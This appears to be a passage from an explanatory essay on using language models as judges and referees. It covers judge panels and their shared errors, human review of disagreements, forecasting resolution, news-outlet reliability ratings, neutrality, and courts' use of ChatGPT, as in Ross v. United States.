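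Other results from the study are mixed. Students and judges ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order, which suggests some common standard. But for two of the prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step on whether the restriction had a legitimate aim, while the students found more problems in the step on whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The judge models may share a standard for good legal reasoning that differs from the students'. The judges also marked more steps as missing than the students did, and agreement on a few zeros could have raised their alpha considerably.

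The study therefore shows that agreement among model judges is not enough to validate them, but it doesn't show that they share an error. Showing that would take more cases and a more reliable human standard. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which also used cases from this court, found that 30 documents were too few to reliably measure agreement between models and an expert.

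*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a firmer standard, human labels in which disagreements had been adjudicated. Three current models classified why students had gone wrong in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. Their kappas were 0.755 to 0.781 with one another, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the human labels. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels, no better than the best single model. Adjudicated labels can still be wrong, but this result is stronger evidence that the models shared an interpretation that people rejected.

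Judges also agreed more with one another than with people on SciIntBench, although they matched people well too. The gap was much wider in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), where the model closest to the experts had an average kappa of 0.107 with them and 0.390 with the other models when comparing replies to the same hateful message.

### The case for panels

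The original argument for panels of language models was partly about cost. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4. The table shows agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, on whether answers matched a reference.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Best small judge | Panel of three small judges |
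|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the price. Much of the difference came from GPT-4's poor performance with that prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel was barely better than the best small judge, much as in Kohli's experiment.

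The panel had a clearer advantage in fairness. On one set of questions, each model that also served as a judge overrated its own answers more than the other judges did. The panel's errors varied less from one tested model to another, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. A panel member can still favor its own answer, but under majority voting its vote matters only when the others are divided. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that groups of three different models, using the same prompt and scale, reduced average bias by 27.9% and 18.6% on its two tasks.

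A panel also protects against choosing a bad judge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the clinicians' consensus, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74. An evaluator without human labels has good reason to use the panel, while one with enough labels to identify the best judge could use that judge alone and collect one verdict instead of three.

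Labels can also help choose a panel. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, used clinicians' labels to select the best of 455 possible three-judge panels. The selected panel's average kappa with individual clinicians was 0.732, compared with 0.640 between clinicians. The paper rightly does not call the panel more expert, since a majority vote averages out noise that a single clinician's labels contain. Selecting the best of 455 panels on the same labels used to measure agreement probably also inflates the panel's kappa.

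The most accurate individual judges don't necessarily make the best panel. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker but less similar models. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and tested the replacements on the same items, so this small gain needs confirmation on new items.

A panel can't average out a bias that all its members share. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel scored the clinical safety of health assistants almost a point lower than clinicians did. An evaluator can use human labels to detect a constant difference like this and correct for it.

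### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreement within a panel can help an evaluator decide which verdicts people should check. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If people reviewed all the disputed items, they would see about 90% of the panel's errors but would have to read 68% of the items. This is better than reviewing items at random, but it saves only a modest amount of work and misses the 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed.

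These unanimous errors may be concentrated in one kind of verdict. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four systems to search company filings for financial thresholds that lenders had set in loan agreements. When all four reported a threshold, separate reader models confirmed it in 138 of 140 sampled filings. When all four reported none, the readers found one in 16 of 220. The study estimates that all four systems missed the threshold in one in eight of the filings that contained one. None of the 16 sampled misses came from overlooking a clause that the systems had been given, so evaluators should also check whether every judge receives the same incomplete text.

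People therefore need to review a random sample of unanimous verdicts too, especially those where the judges found nothing wrong. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no human labels. The evaluator asks each judge separately about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges accept both claims, they share an error. On written verdicts, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both judges accepted. It cannot detect the rest, where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

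## A model as the agreed referee for subjective questions

Human labels can expose errors that a panel's members share, but only where people accept the labels. People often disagree about whether a project was a failure or whether a news outlet is reliable. The most ambitious proposal for a shared judge is for people who disagree on such questions to accept a model as referee before they know its verdict. Such a referee could be more predictable than a person, but the evidence that it would be neutral is weak, and people who never agreed to it would have little reason to accept its decisions.

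### A referee that people can test in advance

The idea comes from forecasting. On platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, people estimate the probability of future events, and someone later resolves each question by deciding what happened. Partly subjective questions work badly on these platforms because the result depends on the resolver's quirks, which forecasters can't easily predict.

Under the proposal, a platform would replace "Will project X generally be considered a failure in 2026?" with a question about the average verdict of a specified judging procedure over, say, 20 runs. Forecasters could test the procedure beforehand on invented future news. If the verdict was "failure" after a fictional bankruptcy but not after a fictional six-month delay, they would know roughly how severe a setback must be to count as failure.

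Twenty runs are enough for clear cases but not for close ones. If a judge has a 60% chance of answering "failure" on each run, a majority vote over 20 runs has about a one-in-eight chance of going against "failure" and a similar chance of a tie. The platform could instead pay out according to the average, but with yes-or-no verdicts it would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

The same fixed procedure could serve as a baseline for other forecasters. The usual measure for comparing forecasters is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, but a forecaster can get a low score by answering easy questions. Comparing each forecaster with a baseline that answered the same questions at the same time removes much of that advantage. If the baseline gives 50% to an event that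 happens and a new system gives 70%, their scores are 0.25 and 0.09, so the new system is ahead by 0.16. A prediction market could also open at the baseline's estimate instead of 50%.

A frozen baseline would become a worse forecaster as its training data aged, even with access to web search. Its users would eventually have to agree on a replacement.

But advance testing would also let the managers of project X try different press releases on the judge until they found one that made it call the project a success. And a test on invented facts predicts the real verdict only if the judge later receives similar information, which nobody can guarantee if the judge searches the web itself.

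### Agreeing before the verdicts are known

A related argument supports choosing a referee early. On many controversial questions, people don't yet know which side AI-based methods will favour, so they can assess a method by its reliability, and each side may expect to benefit from one that everyone trusts. Once the verdicts are known, the losing side has an incentive to deny that the method is reliable or to switch to one that supports its existing views.

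Trust also takes time to build. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of proposed US laws, has earned it from both parties. In one survey of economists, more than 30 agreed that its forecasts had been credible for both Democratic and Republican proposals, and none disagreed. An AI referee would need a similar record, and it could start building one now by judging questions whose answers later become clear.

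However, advance testing makes it harder to agree on a referee without knowing how it will rule. Anyone who can try a referee on hypothetical facts can also find out which side it favours. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of models' positions on controversial issues, found that the models were nearly unanimous on 26 issues, about a quarter of the total, but disagreed on many others. Claude Opus 4 strongly opposed school uniforms, unlike all the other models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash opposed tenure for teachers. In a dispute about uniforms, the choice of referee would largely determine the verdict.

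Every model tested on the full benchmark also favoured the "pro" side more often than the "con" side, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 78.8% of its responses. If this comes partly from a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, whoever words the question has an advantage. Early agreement on a model as referee is therefore more realistic for a long series of varied questions, where each side can expect to win some, than for a single dispute.

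### Sampling across models, prompts and perspectives

A later version of the proposal, called opinion fuzzing, tries to account for how one model's answer varies between runs and wordings. The evaluator would put the question to several models in 4 to 20 wordings, and ask each model to answer from several perspectives, such as those of an expert and a sceptic. The spread of the answers would show how much the result depends on the model, wording and perspective. At late-2025 prices, 400 short queries cost between 11 cents and $3.80, depending on the model.

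Successful forecasting bots use a simple form of this. In a contest in late 2024, 76% of the prize winners queried a model repeatedly and took the mean or median. The top bot combined three runs of GPT-4o with five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the rest. The bots were forecasting events with factual outcomes, so their results provide little evidence about subjective questions.

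By the proposal's own account, sampling can measure the variation but can't eliminate it, and models with correlated errors may agree on a wrong answer. A model told to play a sceptic may not argue as real sceptics do. Sampling also doesn't settle how much background research the models should do first.

Another problem with using models as a referee is that somebody has to choose which models and wordings to sample, and that choice can change the verdict. Suppose three models call project X a failure in 90%, 60% and 20% of their runs. The average is 57%, so the project counts as a failure. Adding a fourth model that calls it a failure in 20% of its runs lowers the average to 47.5% and reverses the result. The parties could reduce this risk by accepting a verdict only when nearly all the models and wordings produce it, and cancelling the question otherwise.

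### Accuracy on questions with a factual answer

Models can already resolve clear factual questions well. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. If the three disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 gave another verdict.

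An expert forecaster then checked 100 resolutions by hand and found four errors. After allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. About 71% of the questions resolved as "no", so a resolver that always answered "no" would have been wrong far more often. Each check took 13 minutes on average, even with AI help.

Two of the four errors were questions that the system should have cancelled because the required data didn't exist. The expert found three such questions in the sample, and the system cancelled only one. The Gemini agents would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions. All five cancellations came from Claude, which saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. A platform that wants its referee to cancel unanswerable questions would have to test for this separately.

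The agents also made some of the same mistakes. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Such additions don't always make the news, and the Gemini agents resolved the question incorrectly after finding no reports of them. Another vote from the same model would be unlikely to fix an error like this.

The 95% accuracy doesn't apply to subjective questions. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 questions and kept only those that other agents rated as "great" for clarity and almost certain to be resolvable automatically. The expert could also look up what had happened. For a question such as whether project X was a failure, two careful experts might reach opposite answers, and no record would show which was right.

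### Political asymmetry in ratings of news outlets

Ratings of news outlets are closer to the disputes a referee would have to settle. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepages of 2,286 outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets against published standards. The models correctly labelled 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also labelled about a third of the reliable ones as unreliable.

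Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models may misjudge ordinary right-leaning journalism as unreliable. They don't treat the difference as proof of partisan preference, but a reliable outlet is wrongly rejected whatever the cause. Newer models may have smaller asymmetries than the older ones tested here, but a model used to referee political questions would need the same test.

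The researchers also tested the models with only an outlet's web address. GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. Both models could apparently rely on what they had learned about an outlet in training. This is a problem for testing a referee on hypothetical facts, because a model that relies on its training may give much the same verdict whatever new facts the parties supply.

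People without expertise did not provide a better standard. Fifty participants rated Italian outlets using a fixed procedure, and their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps and rejected 77% of the outlets that the participants considered reliable. Both ranked factual accuracy as the top criterion, but the agent usually placed openness about ownership in its top three, while people rarely chose it. A model that matched the experts could therefore still seem wrong to much of the public.

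### Neutrality when people disagree

A model that gives balanced answers in conversation may take sides when judging. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on about 900 questions with no agreed answer, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. In one condition, the model answered the question itself and could call it debatable. In another, it compared two short answers, one for each side, and could declare a tie.

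All five models were less neutral when they compared answers than when they wrote their own. Results were more mixed when the models scored each answer separately: they gave equal scores less often on political controversies and matters of taste, but more often on ambiguous sentences. Neutrality also fell on most topics when two copies of a model debated the question before a third picked a winner. So a company can't show that its model would be a neutral referee by pointing to the balanced answers it gives in chat.

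The experiment is weaker evidence that the models hold fixed opinions. The prompt asked which answer was better, on grounds such as accuracy and depth, and a judge can prefer one side's argument without sharing its view. Radharapu and colleagues also found that the share of ties stayed much the same when different models debated, which they take as a sign of an inherent stance. But a judge could declare equally few ties while favouring different sides depending on which models debated.

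They also acknowledge that neutrality is sometimes the wrong goal. Their benchmark includes the question whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and people disagree about whether that question is open. The parties would have to agree on which questions deserve neutrality before asking a referee to be neutral.

People are not perfectly consistent on such questions either. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that models were at least as consistent as its human participants across reworded and related questions. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks. The gap was about 17% for GPT-4o on related questions, but more than twofold for Llama 3.

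### ChatGPT and common knowledge in Ross v. United States

*Ross v. United States* (2025), a D.C. Court of Appeals case, shows how much depends on the wording of the question. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day, with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. On appeal, the government argued that it was common knowledge that a dog would suffer in those conditions. The court overturned the conviction by two votes to one, because the government had not shown how hot the car was, and an animal control officer had testified that the dog looked fine.

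Both sides put questions to ChatGPT and compared the answers with the court's earlier decisions.

| Who asked | Question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car in these conditions? | Yes, very harmful |
| Dissent | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | It depends on several factors |
| Majority | What was a clean, working ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid worth in 2012? | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
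| Dissent | Was that car worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt"? | Probably, but it depends on factors such as mileage |

Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, used the first two answers to support the conviction. The court had previously overturned a conviction in a case like the German shepherd's, so ChatGPT seemed to separate the clear case from the doubtful one. The majority replied with the example of the Dodge. In an earlier case, the court had found too little evidence that such a car was worth $1,000, but ChatGPT's estimate suggested that it was. When Deahl added the legal standard of proof to the question, ChatGPT's new answer matched the earlier decision.

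Neither side treated ChatGPT as an authority. The majority doubted that it was a good proxy for common knowledge, and Deahl wrote that it was "definitely not", because it can answer questions that most people can't, such as which element has atomic number 41. Judge John Howard, who agreed with the majority, approved of how both colleagues had used ChatGPT because neither had delegated the decision to it.

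A more consistent model would not have resolved the disagreement. Three of Deahl's law clerks asked ChatGPT the same question about the dog, and all three answers began with "Yes". But the question left out the officer's testimony and the shade from a nearby tree, both of which mattered to the majority. Deahl thought there had been very little shade. The judges also disagreed about whether general knowledge of hot cars could replace evidence about this car. To use ChatGPT as a referee, they would first have had to agree on the facts and the legal question, which were most of what they disagreed about.

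### Model output as evidence of shared understanding

Some legal scholars see a more modest role for models, as evidence of what most people think. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) point out in *Majoritarian Signals* that many legal standards depend on shared understandings, such as the ordinary meaning of a word in a contract or what counts as reasonable care. Courts can use surveys, dictionaries and expert witnesses to find out what people think, but these are often expensive, outdated or inconsistent. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, so their most common responses may reflect common usage.

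Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite a study that found a correlation of 0.50 between gender associations in language models' word representations and the actual shares of men and women in different jobs. The two are related, but the associations account for only a quarter of the variation in those shares between jobs. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren therefore want courts to treat model output as evidence that the other side can challenge, not as a definitive answer. They also warn that careless use could entrench old prejudices.

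Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not ready even to help judges interpret legal texts. They identify a reliability gap, in which small changes to a prompt or the model's settings can alter the outcome of a case. They also identify an epistemic gap, which concerns validity, because even a perfectly stable answer might not measure how people understand a word.

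Chatbot training widens the second gap. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers train it further to be helpful and polite, often using examples from a small group of workers or from other models. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", which it traces to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. This objection is weaker against a model that has had only the first stage of training. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren consider methods that use such models, including having a model complete a sentence instead of asking a chatbot for its opinion.

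Curl and colleagues object most strongly to the power that developers would gain. They report that xAI's Grok 3 was for a time instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Supporters compare a model to a law clerk who helps a judge with research, but judges choose and supervise their clerks, whereas a company controls its model. Even if the model were frozen, the parties would still be subject to the choices its developer had already made.

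### Predictability, correctness and legitimacy

A model can be a predictable referee if everyone can run it with the same prompt and information, but its verdicts can still be wrong. The parties could check them where a question concerns public opinion. For example, a survey could estimate the answer to "Will project X generally be considered a failure?" If the model's verdicts matched surveys about many past projects, people would have a good reason to use it as a cheap substitute for the next survey. But the parties can't check a verdict on whether the project really was a failure unless they first agree on what counts as failure.

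Legitimacy depends on who agreed to the procedure. Two forecasters can fairly let a referee they both consider biased settle their bet, because they know about the bias in advance and can allow for it. This makes prediction markets a good place to try using a model as referee. But the market price would then estimate the probability that the model's verdict is "failure", so a newspaper that reported it as the probability of failure would mislead its readers.

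The situation is different for people who did not choose the referee, such as a news outlet that a platform labels unreliable or a defendant in a criminal trial. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that people accept court decisions largely because judges reason from the law to a conclusion. A model can produce a persuasive opinion without reasoning this way, so a defendant has no reason to accept its verdict just because the opinion is well written or the verdict is predictable.
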